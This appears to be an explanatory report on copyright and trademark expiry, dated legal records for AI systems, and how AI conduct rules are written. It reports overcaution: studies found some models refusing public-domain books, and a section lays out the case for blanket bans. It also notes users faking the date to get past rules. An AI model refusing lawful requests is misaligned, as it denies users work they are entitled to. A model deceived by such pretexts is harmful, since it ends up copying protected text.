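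Disney's first Pooh film, *Winnie the Pooh and the Honey Tree*, came out in 1966 and stays under American copyright until 2062. British copyright probably ends at the same time, though the term is calculated differently. Richard Sherman, who wrote the film's songs with his brother, died in 2024, and 70 years from his death would run to the end of 2094. But if the United States is the film's country of origin, the British term also ends in 2062 under the rule of the shorter term.

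A translation also has a separate copyright from the original. Alexander Lenard translated *Winnie-the-Pooh* into Latin and died in 1972, the same year as Pearson. His version is therefore under copyright in Canada until 2043, although Milne's English text has been in the public domain there since 2007. A Canadian Latinist may make a new translation of the English text but may not copy Lenard's.

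Mickey Mouse's features enter the public domain at different times. In the United States, the short film *Steamboat Willie* (1928) has been in the public domain since 2024, and so has Mickey as he appears in it, in black and white and without gloves. He first wore gloves in 1929, so they entered the public domain in 2025. The wizard's hat from *Fantasia* (1940) stays under copyright until 2036. An image generator asked for "the public domain Mickey Mouse" has to leave out the later features, even though most pictures of Mickey presumably have them. Stephens thinks *Steamboat Willie* has probably been in the public domain in Canada for years.

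### Why a trademark can outlast copyright

A trademark is a name, picture or other sign that shows which business a product comes from. Copyright ends so that everyone can eventually use the work. A trademark has no similar reason to end, because buyers rely on it for as long as the business uses it. In the United States and the United Kingdom, an owner can renew a registration every ten years without limit, but an owner who stops using the mark can lose it. British law allows others to have a registration cancelled after five years without use, and American law presumes after three years without use that the owner has abandoned the mark.

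Within its territory, a trademark registration covers only the goods or services it lists, which trademark offices sort into numbered classes. Books are in class 16 and toys in class 28. A name may be available for books but taken for toys, although famous marks often get wider protection.

Disney has British trademarks for the name Winnie-the-Pooh and for drawings of several characters. The Intellectual Property Office expects them to last beyond the copyright in Milne's books. A system asked about a Pooh product in January 2027 therefore has to check the trademark register as well as whether the copyright has expired. A sign that isn't on the register may still be protected, since both countries also protect some unregistered signs.

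If trademarks could stop people copying the work itself, copyright would in effect never end. The US Supreme Court addressed this in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had a 1949 television series about the Second World War, based on a book by Dwight Eisenhower. It did not renew the copyright, which ended in 1977. In 1995 Dastar bought tapes of the series, cut it to about half its length, and sold the result on video under its own name without crediting Fox.

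Fox argued that Dastar was misleading buyers about the origin of the videos. The Court ruled that "origin" in American trademark law means the maker of the physical product. Dastar had made the videos, so its name on the box was accurate. The Court said that treating the original creator as the origin would create "a species of mutant copyright law".

Dastar still lost the copyright claim over the book. The publisher had renewed the book's copyright, and in 2005 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Dastar's videos infringed it. A system that checked only the series' copyright would have cleared the videos for release.

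The *Dastar* ruling protects someone who copies a public domain work and sells it under their own name, but it does not allow them to use another company's mark as a brand. Disney has used a clip from *Steamboat Willie* as a film studio logo since 2007, so the same few seconds of animation are free to copy but also part of a mark that buyers associate with Disney.

In 2017 the EFTA Court, which interprets European single-market law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, ruled that an expired copyright is not enough by itself to refuse to register a work as a trademark. A trademark office can refuse if registration would seriously threaten a fundamental interest of society, such as keeping works of art free for everyone. It can also refuse on ordinary grounds, for example that the public would not see a sculpture as a brand. The case concerned the city of Oslo's applications to register several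 works by the sculptor Gustav Vigeland, who died in 1943. Oslo had owned the copyright, which ended in 2013. After the ruling, the Norwegian appeal board refused the applications.

*Dastar* limits what an owner can do with a trademark, while the Vigeland ruling concerns whether the trademark should exist. Neither ruling gives a simple answer for a character that is already a well-known brand.

The American law firm Morgan & Morgan asked Disney to confirm that it would not object to an advertisement in which Mickey crashes his steamboat into a car driven by Minnie, who telephones the firm for help. The advertisement included a spoken and written notice that Disney had not approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan & Morgan Sues Disney Over Planned Steamboat Willie Ad* (2025). Disney replied that it had trademark rights connected with *Steamboat Willie* and did not give "legal advice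 to third parties", Legal Newsline reports.

In September 2025 the firm asked a federal court in Florida to declare the advertisement lawful, arguing that its legal services do not compete with anything Disney sells. It dropped the case in November, before Disney had filed anything, according to Bloomberg Law's *Injury Firm Drops Steamboat Willie Ad Suit Against Disney* (2025). The dismissal leaves the firm free to sue again. Because no judge ruled on the advertisement, a system should not cite the case as evidence that such advertisements are legal or illegal.

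Disney has also sued a company in California that sold goods with pictures from *Steamboat Willie*. Disney argued that the end of the copyright gave nobody the right to infringe its trademarks. Stephens goes further and writes that imitations of the character would still infringe. That claim is too broad, because trademark infringement usually depends on whether buyers are likely to be confused about who made or approved a product.

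### A story, a poster and a toy

Suppose an American user wants to write a new story about Pooh, make a film of it with a poster, and sell a toy bear. Under copyright law, all three can use the 1926 text and drawings, but the trademark risk is lowest for the story and highest for the toy.

In the story, the name Winnie-the-Pooh identifies a character, and readers have no particular reason to think Disney wrote it. AGG considers a new creative work with a public domain character acceptable as long as it doesn't confuse people about who is behind it. The writer can lower the risk further with a cover that looks nothing like those of Disney's books.

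A poster is also an advertisement, so its design matters more. The title can name Pooh because the film is about him, but lettering or a bear that resembles Disney's could suggest that Disney made the film. That risk is greater for a gentle cartoon for small children than for the 2023 horror film *Winnie-the-Pooh: Blood and Honey*, which viewers would hardly mistake for a Disney production.

A name on a toy's label works as a brand, so buyers may well assume that a bear labelled "Winnie-the-Pooh" comes from Disney or has its permission. It would be safer to sell the bear under the maker's own brand and mention in small print that the design follows the 1926 drawings. The maker should still have a lawyer check the design, because the look of a toy can be a trademark.

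Selling the toy may also affect the film. American courts give creative works extra free-speech protection when they use someone else's mark. In a 2023 case about a dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle, the Supreme Court held that a well-known test for that protection does not apply when a company uses the mark as a brand for its own goods. Courts have not settled whether a film's distributors can lose their protection for a character's name because related companies sell merchandise. Law360's *Judge Certifies Disney 'Toy Story 3' TM Fight For Appeal* describes a case that raises this question about Lotso, the bear in *Toy Story 3*.

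The copyright answer is also different for sales in Britain. The story and the film can use Milne's text from January 2027, but the poster and the toy cannot copy Shepard's drawings until 2047.

### Questions to ask about any work

A system can handle most requests by asking these questions in order:

1. What does the user want to do, in which countries and when?
2. Which parts does the work have, such as text, pictures, music, a recording, a translation or a page layout? If it has a character, which version does the user want?
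3. Who made each part, when did they die, and when and where did the part first come out?
4. Which copyright term applies to each part in each country, and has an extension or a transitional provision changed it?
5. Does an exception alter the date, such as a missing renewal, a co-author who died later, the rule of the shorter term or a revived copyright?
6. If a part is still under copyright, does the user have permission, does an exception such as fair use apply, or can the user leave the part out?
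7. Does anyone use the name or picture as a trademark for similar goods in that country, and would buyers think that the owner made or approved the product?
8. Does any other right remain? In France, for example, an author's right to be named never expires.

If the system can't find a date it needs, such as the year a translator died, it should tell the user which date is missing instead of guessing.

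Suppose a shop in Leeds asks an AI system in December 2026 about selling a tea towel in Britain from February. The towel would show a sentence from *Winnie-the-Pooh* and one of Shepard's drawings. The sentence will be out of copyright on 1 January, but the shop should not print it before then without permission, because copying it in December could still infringe. The drawing is under copyright until 2047, so the shop needs a licence or a new picture that does not copy Shepard's. The system should then check Disney's British trademarks for household textiles and suggest that the shop put its own name on the label.

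## Recording legal facts so that they can be updated

If a system stores a legal answer for the next user as a bare conclusion, such as "auditors are liable up to €1 million", nobody can tell later which country and period it applied to, or whether it still holds. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) links legal answers to the version of the article that supports each one, which exposed 28,540 out-of-date answers. In 2,525 citations, the article number now belongs to a different rule, so a program that checked only whether the article still existed would have missed them.

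A dated record stores a legal conclusion with its jurisdiction, provision, dates and source, so that a program can find the records a new law affects.

### A dated record for auditors' liability

Section 323 of the German Commercial Code limited damages to €1 million for the auditor who negligently approved false accounts in March 2020. The limit for audits of listed companies was €4 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany* (2021).

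On 1 July 2021, a reform, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Finanzmarktintegrität* (2021), replaced both limits with €16 million for listed companies, €4 million for unlisted banks and insurers, and €1.5 million for other companies. If the auditor was grossly negligent, the limits rise to €32 million for unlisted banks and insurers and €12 million for other companies, and there is no limit for listed companies. "The limit rose from €1 million to €1.5 million" is therefore true only for some companies and only for ordinary negligence, and the record has to include those conditions.

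| Field | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Germany | Germany |
| Provision | Commercial Code, section 323(2) | Commercial Code, section 323(2) |
| Rule | Liability up to €1 million per audit | Liability up to €1.5 million per audit |
| Conditions | Negligence; unlisted company | Ordinary negligence; unlisted company other than a bank or insurer |
| Valid from | Unknown, but before March 2020 | 1 July 2021 |
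| Valid to | 30 June 2021 | Open |
| Transitional rule | Covers financial years that began before 1 January 2022 | Covers financial years that began on or after 1 January 2022 |
| Source | Section 323 before the reform | Reform act of 3 June 2021, Article 11 |
| Date checked | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

The transitional rule is in a different statute, the Introductory Act to the Commercial Code. *WPK Magazin 3/2021* (2021), published by the German chamber of auditors (Wirtschaftsprüferkammer), explains that the old limits still apply to audits of any financial year that began before 2022. An auditor who signed off a company's 2021 accounts in March 2022 was therefore under the old limit, although the new text had been in force for eight months. A search filtered by signature date would return the wrong amount.

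The query has to use the start of the financial year instead:

```
find rule
where jurisdiction = Germany
  and provision = Commercial Code, section 323(2)
  and company = unlisted, not a bank or insurer
  and negligence = ordinary
  and financial year start is within the transitional rule
```

| Accounts for | Auditor signs in | Limit returned |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | March 2020 | €1 million |
| 2021 | March 2022 | €1 million |
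| 2022 | March 2023 | €1.5 million |

Sometimes the law leaves it uncertain which value is correct. Other statutes apply the limits in section 323 to different checks, such as those on company mergers, but the reform has no transitional rule for these checks. The chamber argues that courts should apply the reform's existing transitional rule by analogy. It also warns that, until higher courts agree, people who carry out these checks could face the higher limits for any breach since 1 July 2021. A record for a merger check from autumn 2021 should therefore give both amounts and mark the question as unsettled.

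Storing the exact words of the provision also helps, because dates can be wrong. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* reports 2,520 citations whose wording matches a different version from the one indicated by their date.

### When the law changed and when the system found out

A record needs to show both when a rule applied (which database designers call valid time) and when the system learned of it (transaction time). A reviewer can then look up what the system knew on one date about the law that applied on another. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) proposes this kind of lookup.

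For example, the German reform cut the time that one partner in an audit firm may lead the audits of a listed company, bank or insurer from seven years to five. The reform had no transition period for this change, so the shorter limit seemed to apply from 1 July 2021. An act dated 25 June, mainly about notaries, then added a transition period, so that the five-year limit would first apply to financial years beginning after 31 December 2021.

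Suppose a system reads the reform in mid-June but doesn't read the act about notaries until 20 September. On 1 September an audit firm asks whether a partner who has led a bank's audit for six years may do so again for 2021. The system wrongly answers no. If the system later overwrites the old entry, a reviewer will find a correct record and a wrong answer, and will probably blame the model. If the record keeps both time lines, the reviewer can see that it was still wrong on 1 September. The table shows what a "no" would mean on three dates.

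| Answer given on | Five-year limit in the record | Five-year limit in published law | Cause of the "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2021 | From 1 July 2021 | From 1 July 2021 | None, since it was right at the time |
| 1 September 2021 | From 1 July 2021 | For financial years from 2022 | The system updated late |
| 1 October 2021 | For financial years from 2022 | For financial years from 2022 | The model misread the record |

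Telling the first two cases apart also requires the publication date of the amending act. In de Martim's design, every version links to the act that created it and to the act that ended it, and each act has its own date. The operator may still want to contact the firm that asked in June, because the answer it received has since become wrong.

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a review of legal retrieval, compares four ways to store law over time. The simplest is to keep a full copy of the text for each date, but near-identical copies can crowd other provisions out of the search results. Adding a start and end date to each fact avoids the copies but doesn't record the act that changed the law. An event-based design stores that act too, and a "bitemporal" design keeps two time lines.

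Several recent designs store these records as a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. *An Ontology-Driven Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025) gives each provision a series of dated versions and gives each version a separate text for every language. Translations need their own dates because they often lag behind the original. The English translation of the German Commercial Code on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's legislation website, includes amendments up to July 2017 in its first book, December 2020 in its second and August 2021 in its third.

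Even if a graph has good dates, a model that writes its own database query can leave out the date condition and still get a result that looks normal. De Martim would instead let the model choose from a fixed set of operations, such as finding the valid version of a provision, and log each one. The model could still pick the wrong provision, but a reviewer could see the mistake in the log. The paper is a specification without test results. The output can only be as good as the data, as De Martim acknowledges, and a wrong date in the graph would produce the same wrong answer every time.

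### Whether to store the rule or the answer

When a formula gives the answer, as with most copyright terms, it is better to store the rule and the facts and calculate the result when someone asks. E. H. Shepard's death in 1976 is a permanent fact, but "protected until 2047" depends on a law that can change. When Canada lengthened its copyright term, stored expiry dates for authors who had died since 1972 became twenty years too early. A system that calculated the dates needed only the new rules.

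The system has to store a court's ruling, along with the court, the date and whether an appeal is pending, because no formula can predict the outcome. For the same reason, it has to store a trademark's registration status, and the record should give the status found in the register and the date someone checked it.

A system can also store calculated answers to save time, provided it links each answer to the rule used to calculate it. When a rule changes, a program can then find the answers that depend on it and recalculate them.

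### Systems that already keep dated records

Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada publish their statutes as they stood on past dates. Their collection for Thailand has 394,943 dated versions of 106,041 sections, an average of nearly four per section.

Websites differ in how they mark a provision that is still in force. JUSLINE's *§ 103z2 BWG* (2026), a page on a private Austrian legal website, lists a section of the Banking Act as in force from 19 February 2026 to 31 December 9999, a placeholder for "no known end". Canada's official site instead uses the date of its latest update as the end date. A program that imports from both has to convert these dates into an open end date.

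The Austrian page also separates the law's validity from the date up to which legislation was checked, 21 February 2026. The section on that page postpones parts of sections 77 and 77e until 10 January 2030, so a system that retrieved only section 77e could apply the new wording almost four years early.

The page links to the amending act with a web address that follows the European Legislation Identifier (ELI), a system of standard web addresses and descriptive fields for legislation. The address contains the gazette's name and part, the year and the act's number, so a program can find an act without searching for its title. The EU's member states agreed on ELI in 2012, but using it is voluntary and each country chooses its own address pattern.

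Akoma Ntoso is a format for labelling the sections, definitions, cross-references and amendments in a legal text. It can also attach dates to them, so a program can extract one paragraph as it stood on a given day. Neither standard settles legal questions, such as whether the date of signature or the start of the financial year counts.

HathiTrust, a digital library founded by American universities, uses codes to control access to millions of scanned books. The code "pd" means in the public domain worldwide, "pdus" means in the public domain in the United States, and "icus" means under copyright there. A second code gives the reason, for example that staff searched the renewal records. The website combines the rights code with the visitor's location to decide whether to show the full text. This works for a large collection, but the codes separate only the United States from everywhere else,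 so they cannot record that Milne's text is in the public domain in Canada and under copyright in Britain.

Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, requires a file to be free in both the United States and its country of origin. When volunteers delete a picture that is still under copyright, they can list it under the year its copyright ends, so that someone can restore it then. *Pooh entered the Public Domain* (Vysotsky, 2022) describes a dispute in January 2022 over Shepard's drawings of Pooh. Users uploaded the drawings when the American copyright ended, and others proposed deleting them because most European countries protect them until 2047. If the drawings had gone on the 2047 list, that year would have been a stored answer, which volunteers would have had to correct by hand if the copyright term changed.

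### Where to keep a legal fact

A developer can keep a fact in the model's weights, in the system prompt or in a database, or leave the model to search for it each time.

| Place | Cost of an update | Traceability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training or editing, then new tests | No reliable link to a source | The model confidently applies a stale rule |
| System prompt | A few minutes, but the text takes up space in every request | Good if the author includes source and date | Nobody remembers to change it |
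| Database | A new record and a legal check | Source, dates and past values | A wrong or missing record affects every user |
| Live search | None in advance, but every question takes longer | A link to a page that may change | The search finds current text for an old case |

A database is the best place for facts that many users need or that an agent will act on. Live search suits rare questions and can confirm that a record is still current. The prompt can hold a few instructions, for example to look up the limit on an auditor's liability instead of recalling it. Prior and colleagues give the example of STARA, a research tool built on a database. It surveys statutes by working through their text, and its operators can keep it current by replacing that text.

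### Changing the facts in a model's weights

Researchers can edit individual facts in a trained model. One well-known method, ROME, treats part of the network as a lookup table from subjects to facts about them. It makes a small change to the weights so that the model returns a new fact about a chosen subject. This takes much less computation than retraining.

Editing a new legal fact into a model often fails to change its answers to related questions. A model edited to give a new legal limit might still use the old one to calculate a company's damages. Many edits in a row can also damage the model's other knowledge.

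A bigger problem is that an old legal rule usually still applies to past periods. Replacing "€1 million" with "€1.5 million" would correct the answer for the 2022 accounts but make it wrong for the 2019 accounts. The model needs both amounts and the condition that determines which one applies, which are easy to store in a database but hard to write into the model's weights.

Retraining a model only on new law has a similar effect, because the model can lose what it learned earlier. Santosh and Vuong (2025) try to prevent this in *LexTempus* by freezing the original model and adding adapters, which are small trainable modules. They feed the model European court judgments in date order. When its predictions of new text suddenly get worse, the system adds an adapter, which starts as a copy of the previous one. Only the newest adapter continues to learn, so the older ones retain what they learned.

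LexTempus blends its adapters according to how similar a text is to the material each adapter learned from. It does not use the date of the case, so two questions about an auditor's liability that differ only in the year would probably get almost the same blend. The method therefore cannot be relied on to choose the version of the law in force.

The experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and judgments of the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights. They measured how well the model predicted and wrote legal text, not whether it applied the right version of a rule. But one result supports keeping old material. A model trained on all the training judgments predicted later judgments better than one trained on only the more recent half, which in turn did better than one trained on only the older half.

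Another design, *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025), does use dates. It trains separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. For each question, the system switches off every model whose slice ends after the question's date and combines the predictions of the rest. This keeps out later knowledge, but the law can change a lot in two years. If the slices follow calendar years, a question dated December 2022 would be answered using only models trained on text from 2020 or earlier. Text from a given period also discusses older and future laws, so its publication date is only a rough guide to the law it describes.

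Adapters can also separate jurisdictions. *ProMALex* (2025) shares a model's lower layers between similar legal systems and gives each system its own adapters in the higher layers. This design predicted legal text better than either one shared model or a separate model for each jurisdiction. It may help with the law of small countries, but it doesn't provide a date or source for any particular rule.

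### Keeping the records current

Changes with a known date are the easiest to manage. When someone adds a record, they can also enter the next date it might change, such as 1 January for copyright or 10 January 2030 for the Austrian banking rules. The system can prepare the new version in advance, but shortly before the change it should check whether the legislature has moved the date, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI.

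Other changes require alerts from official gazettes. An alert that searches only the titles of new acts will miss many of these changes. The transition period for audit partners was in an act about notaries, so the alert has to search the full text for every provision in the database. Amendments are common. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 55% of the 1,031 acts passed by Thailand's parliament since 2002 amended or repealed earlier ones. A model can read each new act and suggest which records to change, but a person should approve the dates and transitional rules. Court rulings and registers need separate alerts because they may not appear in the gazette.

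Since alerts can fail, every record should also expire if nobody has checked it for a set time. An earlier benchmark by Akarajaradwong and colleagues gives a rough guide to how long. It used Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code as it stood in 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations were out of date. At that rate, a database of 1,000 records would contain about 12 stale ones after a year without checks and 23 after two. Tax law often changes faster. France cut its corporate tax rate every year from 2019 to 2022, so a record of that rate needed checking at least once a year.

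An expired record may still be correct, so the system shouldn't delete it. It can search for the current text or include the date of the last check in its scope statement. An agent about to make a payment or file a document should wait until someone has renewed the record.

Each group of records also needs a named person who receives the alerts and has the authority to change or withdraw entries. For the auditors' records, that person would have to decide what answer the system gives a firm that checked a merger in autumn 2021, and watch for the first higher court ruling on which limit applies.

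## Writing rules of conduct that neither go stale nor forbid too much

An accurate record of the law is no use if a model's instructions require it to refuse anyway. Developers and operators often write these instructions as short bans, such as "never draw Mickey Mouse" or "never reproduce a long passage from a book." Such bans are easy to write and follow, but they also forbid many lawful acts.

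| Request | Why it can be lawful |
|---|---|
| An American wants a picture of Mickey as he looks in *Steamboat Willie* | The film's American copyright has expired |
| A Canadian in 2020 wants a chapter of Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* | The novel was free in Canada, though not yet in the United States |
| A critic in Berlin wants to quote a paragraph from a new novel in a review | German law allows quotation for such a purpose |
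| A toy maker wants sketches of Mickey in his wizard's hat | The company has a licence from Disney |

Someone who later reads the rule "never draw Mickey Mouse" can't tell whether it was written before or after the film's copyright expired. They also can't tell whether the concern was copyright, trademarks or a contract, so they can't check whether it still applies.

### Rewriting a rule step by step

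A ban on reproducing long passages from books is more accurate if it includes the reason. Copying a substantial part of a protected book without permission can infringe copyright. With that reason included, a model can exclude Dickens's novels from the ban because they are out of copyright. If the real reason is a contract with a publisher, the rule should give that instead, because a contract can forbid lawful copying and has its own end date.

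Explaining the reason for a rule can also help a model notice that the rule is out of date. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, an instruction does not apply if the model suspects that the instruction is mistaken. The model has little basis for suspecting a mistake when a rule bans something without explaining why.

The rule should apply only if the book is under copyright in a relevant country, and two countries may be relevant. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is out of copyright in Britain, but a service that produces the text for a British user on servers in Virginia makes a copy in the United States, where the book is protected until 2045. The rule also needs exceptions for licences and lawful quotation.

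A rule against copying "long" passages needs a numerical limit, which the law rarely provides. *LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024) explains that European copyright law has no minimum length below which copying is always allowed. The paper borrows a limit of 160 characters, roughly 25 to 30 words, from a German law on online platforms. That law presumes, under certain further conditions, that users may upload extracts up to that length. An operator can use the same number as a precaution, but should not present it to users as the legal limit.

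The rule should then name the facts to look up, without including the facts themselves. A year written into the rule will go out of date, while a reference to a database of dated records will not, provided someone maintains the database. The rule also has to cover missing facts and give a date for its next review. The result could look like this:

| Part | Text of the rule |
|---|---|
| Reason | Copying a substantial part of a protected book without permission can infringe copyright. |
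| Conditions | Do not reproduce more than 160 characters in a row from a book that is under copyright in the user's country or where our servers make the copy. Exceptions: the account has a licence for the book, or the user is quoting a passage to discuss it and the law of both countries allows that. |
| Facts to look up | The status of the text, and of any translation, in both countries on today's date, from the rights database. |
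| If a fact is missing | If the answer depends on the user's country, ask for it. If the database has no entry for the book, offer a summary and tell the user which fact is missing. |
| Review | The rights team reviews this rule every January and whenever the law on copyright terms or quotation changes. Next review: 4 January 2027. |

If a user in Leeds asks an American service for the first chapter of *Winnie-the-Pooh* on 31 December 2026, the rule leads to a refusal. A day later, the same unedited rule allows the chapter.

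The longer rule also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Mueller and colleagues saw GPT-4 give the correct publication date of a public domain book and still claim the book was under copyright. It is safer to have a program work out a book's copyright status and pass the model one of three results for each country: free, protected or unknown.

### How models treated free and protected books

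Two 2024 studies tested whether models could tell copyrighted books from those in the public domain. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the rates they reported are out of date, but the mistakes are still worth knowing about.

*SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 100 best-selling books that are out of copyright in most countries and 50 that are protected in most. It also used poems, song lyrics and 20 books whose copyright status differs between countries. Some prompts named a book and asked for its first 100 words. Others contained only the book's first 50 words, to see whether the model would continue the text. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize" and measured the longest run of words that each response copied from the book.

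The table averages both kinds of prompt for five of the eight models.

| Model | Refused protected books | Refused free books | Longest copied run, protected | Longest copied run, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 3 words | 3 words |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2% | 5 words | 59 words |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 4% | 11 words | 54 words |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 4% | 8 words | 20 words |
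| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% | 7 words | 11 words |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for public-domain and copyrighted books equally often. When the prompt named the book, it refused every request in both groups. In one example, Claude 3 described *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, as copyrighted. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused requests for some public-domain books but for none of the copyrighted ones, the reverse of what copyright would justify.

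GPT-4o did best when the prompt named the book, refusing 98% of protected books and at most 4% of free ones. A model could therefore already separate the two groups well in 2024. But when the prompt contained only a book's opening words, GPT-4o refused none of the protected books.

Mueller and colleagues tested seven models on 20 protected and 20 public domain books. Their prompts imitated users who want as much of the original text as possible, for instance to write an essay. They counted only copied passages longer than 160 characters and allowed for small differences, such as those between British and American spelling. They also labelled a sample of responses by hand, which is more reliable than searching for set phrases.

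| Model | Refused protected books | Refused free books | Characters copied per protected book | Characters copied per free book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 19% | 775 | 33,034 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96% | 91% | 62 | 2,716 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44% | 12% | 697 | 1,899 |

The character counts are totals over all the prompts about a book, of which there were nearly 30 on average.

Mueller and colleagues measured how well a model separates the two groups by dividing the amount it copied from protected books by the amount it copied from free ones. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 0.023, one of the best results, although GPT-3.5 refused nine out of ten requests for free books. Interpreting the ratio therefore also requires the refusal rate for free books.

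The two models reached that score in different ways. Between the June and November 2023 versions, GPT-3.5's copying from protected books fell from 2,895 characters per book to 62, but its copying from free books also fell, from 25,390 to 2,716. GPT-4's copying from protected books fell from 3,324 characters to 775, while its copying from free books rose from 23,199 to 33,034. OpenAI had evidently made GPT-3.5 less likely to copy from books in general and GPT-4 better at distinguishing protected books from free ones.

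Both studies contain outdated dates. An appendix to *SHIELD* puts American works published before 1 January 1924 in the public domain. That cut-off was right in 2019 but five years out of date when the study appeared, though Liu and colleagues warn in the paper that their statements on copyright hold only at the time of writing.

Mueller and colleagues classed a book as out of copyright if its author died before 1954, which was right for the EU in 2024. Dale Carnegie died in 1955, so the original text of *How to Win Friends and Influence People* has been out of copyright in most of the EU since January 2026. Anyone who reused the 1954 cut-off today would penalise a model for quoting the book correctly.

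### A rule that looks up the status

Liu and colleagues also built a system that checks a book's copyright status before the model answers. The system compares the request with a collection of protected texts. If it finds a match, it searches for the title on Project Gutenberg, a free library of public domain books, and then asks a model with web search. If the book is protected, the system adds examples to the prompt that show the model when to refuse and when a summary is fine.

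With this system, GPT-4o's refusals of protected books rose from 49% to 100%. Its treatment of free books did not change, because the collection contained only protected texts and free books never set off the check. For the same reason, the system did not reduce existing overblocking, and Claude 3 Haiku still refused 75% of the free books.

The look-up has the weakness that this section's rewritten rule is meant to avoid. It searches for "the copyright status" of a title without specifying a country. Project Gutenberg clears books under American law, so the system could approve a book that is still protected in Germany. The system also stores results for reuse, and a result stored in December may be wrong in January.

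Another experiment in *SHIELD* tested what happens when a book's copyright status is wrong. The researchers added the refusal examples to every request for a public-domain book, as if it were protected. Llama 2 then refused 64% of the requests, Llama 3 refused 96% and Mistral refused all of them. These were small models, and a current one might reject the wrong status, but an operator should not count on the model to correct a bad rule.

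How an operator enforces a ban also matters. One method, MemFree, stops a model from producing word sequences that appear in a protected text, but does not make it refuse. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 for the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book with MemFree switched on, it started correctly and then made up the rest. A user could easily mistake the invented text for a real quotation. An honest refusal with a summary would have been better for both the user and the author.

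### What image generators block

A ban on a character's name can be too narrow as well as too broad. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?*, found that leading image and video generators could produce close likenesses of characters owned by companies such as Sony, Marvel and Nintendo, sometimes from a prompt that only described the character. A filter that blocks the name "Mickey Mouse" would stop an illustrator who wants the 1928 version, but might let through a request for a cheerful cartoon mouse in red shorts and white gloves.

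Wang and colleagues' result concerns protected characters. A generator could get a perfect score on such a test by refusing to draw any character. To detect an overbroad rule, a test also needs characters that are free to use, just as Mueller and colleagues needed books that were free to use.

Filters also differ between companies. *Content Policy & Copyright*, a help page from Scenario, which offers many image models, describes Google's filters as the strictest, blocking many references to brands and characters even when the user only wants a similar style. It describes OpenAI's image model as more flexible on fictional characters and ByteDance's models as moderately strict, though they still block many Western characters and brands. It says Flux 2, an open model, has the lightest filter. These are a vendor's impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that whether someone can get a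 lawful picture depends partly on which company's model they use.

Some of these limits come from agreements. In February 2026 the Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, demanded that ByteDance stop its tools from infringing copyright. On 17 August the two sides agreed to strengthen the protections in ByteDance's video model Seedance and image model Seedream, according to ETtoday's *生成電影角色引發版權疑慮 字節跳動與好萊塢現達成AI著作權協議* (2026). An operator that writes a rule to carry out such an agreement should record the agreement as the reason. Otherwise a later editor might delete the rule when a copyright expires, even though the agreement still requires it, or keep it after the agreement has ended.

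A rule about pictures also has to cover trademarks, so it should depend on how the picture will be used. The rule for *Steamboat Willie* could allow a drawing for a comic in the United States but require human review if the user wants the same drawing as the logo on a box of toys.

### What OpenAI's guidelines leave open

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec contained a rule called "Comply with applicable laws". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, quotes the rule's main sentence: the assistant "must not engage in illegal activity". *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from the first version, from 2024, that the assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights". The February 2025 version still listed the rule on creators' rights.

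Neither sentence mentions a country or a date. "Applicable" implies that only some laws apply, but the model still has to decide whether a British user's request falls under British law, American law or both. "Their intellectual property rights" implies that the rights still exist, but gives the model no way to find out when they end. A model could follow both sentences and still refuse to quote Dickens because it wrongly believes his work is under copyright.

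An advantage of general wording is that a rule referring to "applicable laws" won't need updating when Canada changes its copyright term, whereas a list of protected authors would. General rules like this work well as long as something else, such as a rights database, supplies the place and date.

OpenAI also revises the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 removed outdated guidance written for models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The company's summary of the update mentions no change to the rules on law or creators' rights. But every rule of conduct needs this kind of maintenance, which is easier when the rule's purpose is clear.

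### The case for fixed bans

Lawsuits give companies a strong reason to ban too much, because a case can be expensive even for a company that eventually wins. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the image generator Midjourney over their characters. On 29 September 2026, a judge approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to hand over evidence by copying all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). Grant's *Midjourney strikes back* (2026) reports that Midjourney, in turn, wants the studios to disclose how they use AI.

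A company usually loses much less from a wrongful refusal than from an infringement. Suppose 1,000 users ask for passages from old novels and 950 of the requests are lawful. A ban prevents 50 infringements but blocks 950 lawful uses. The company could be sued over the 50 infringements, while the ban mostly harms the 950 users, few of whom will complain. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to ban more than is good for its users.

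Fixed bans are also easier to check than rules with conditions. A tester can check a ban on drawing Mickey Mouse just by looking at the model's pictures. To test a rule with conditions, someone has to work out the right answer for each country and date, and update those answers every January as copyrights expire.

Users can also lie to get around conditions, which they would have no reason to do under a fixed ban. Some of Mueller and colleagues' prompts asked the model to pretend that it was 2090, when the copyright in many of today's books will have expired. A person can just as easily claim to live in another country or have a licence.

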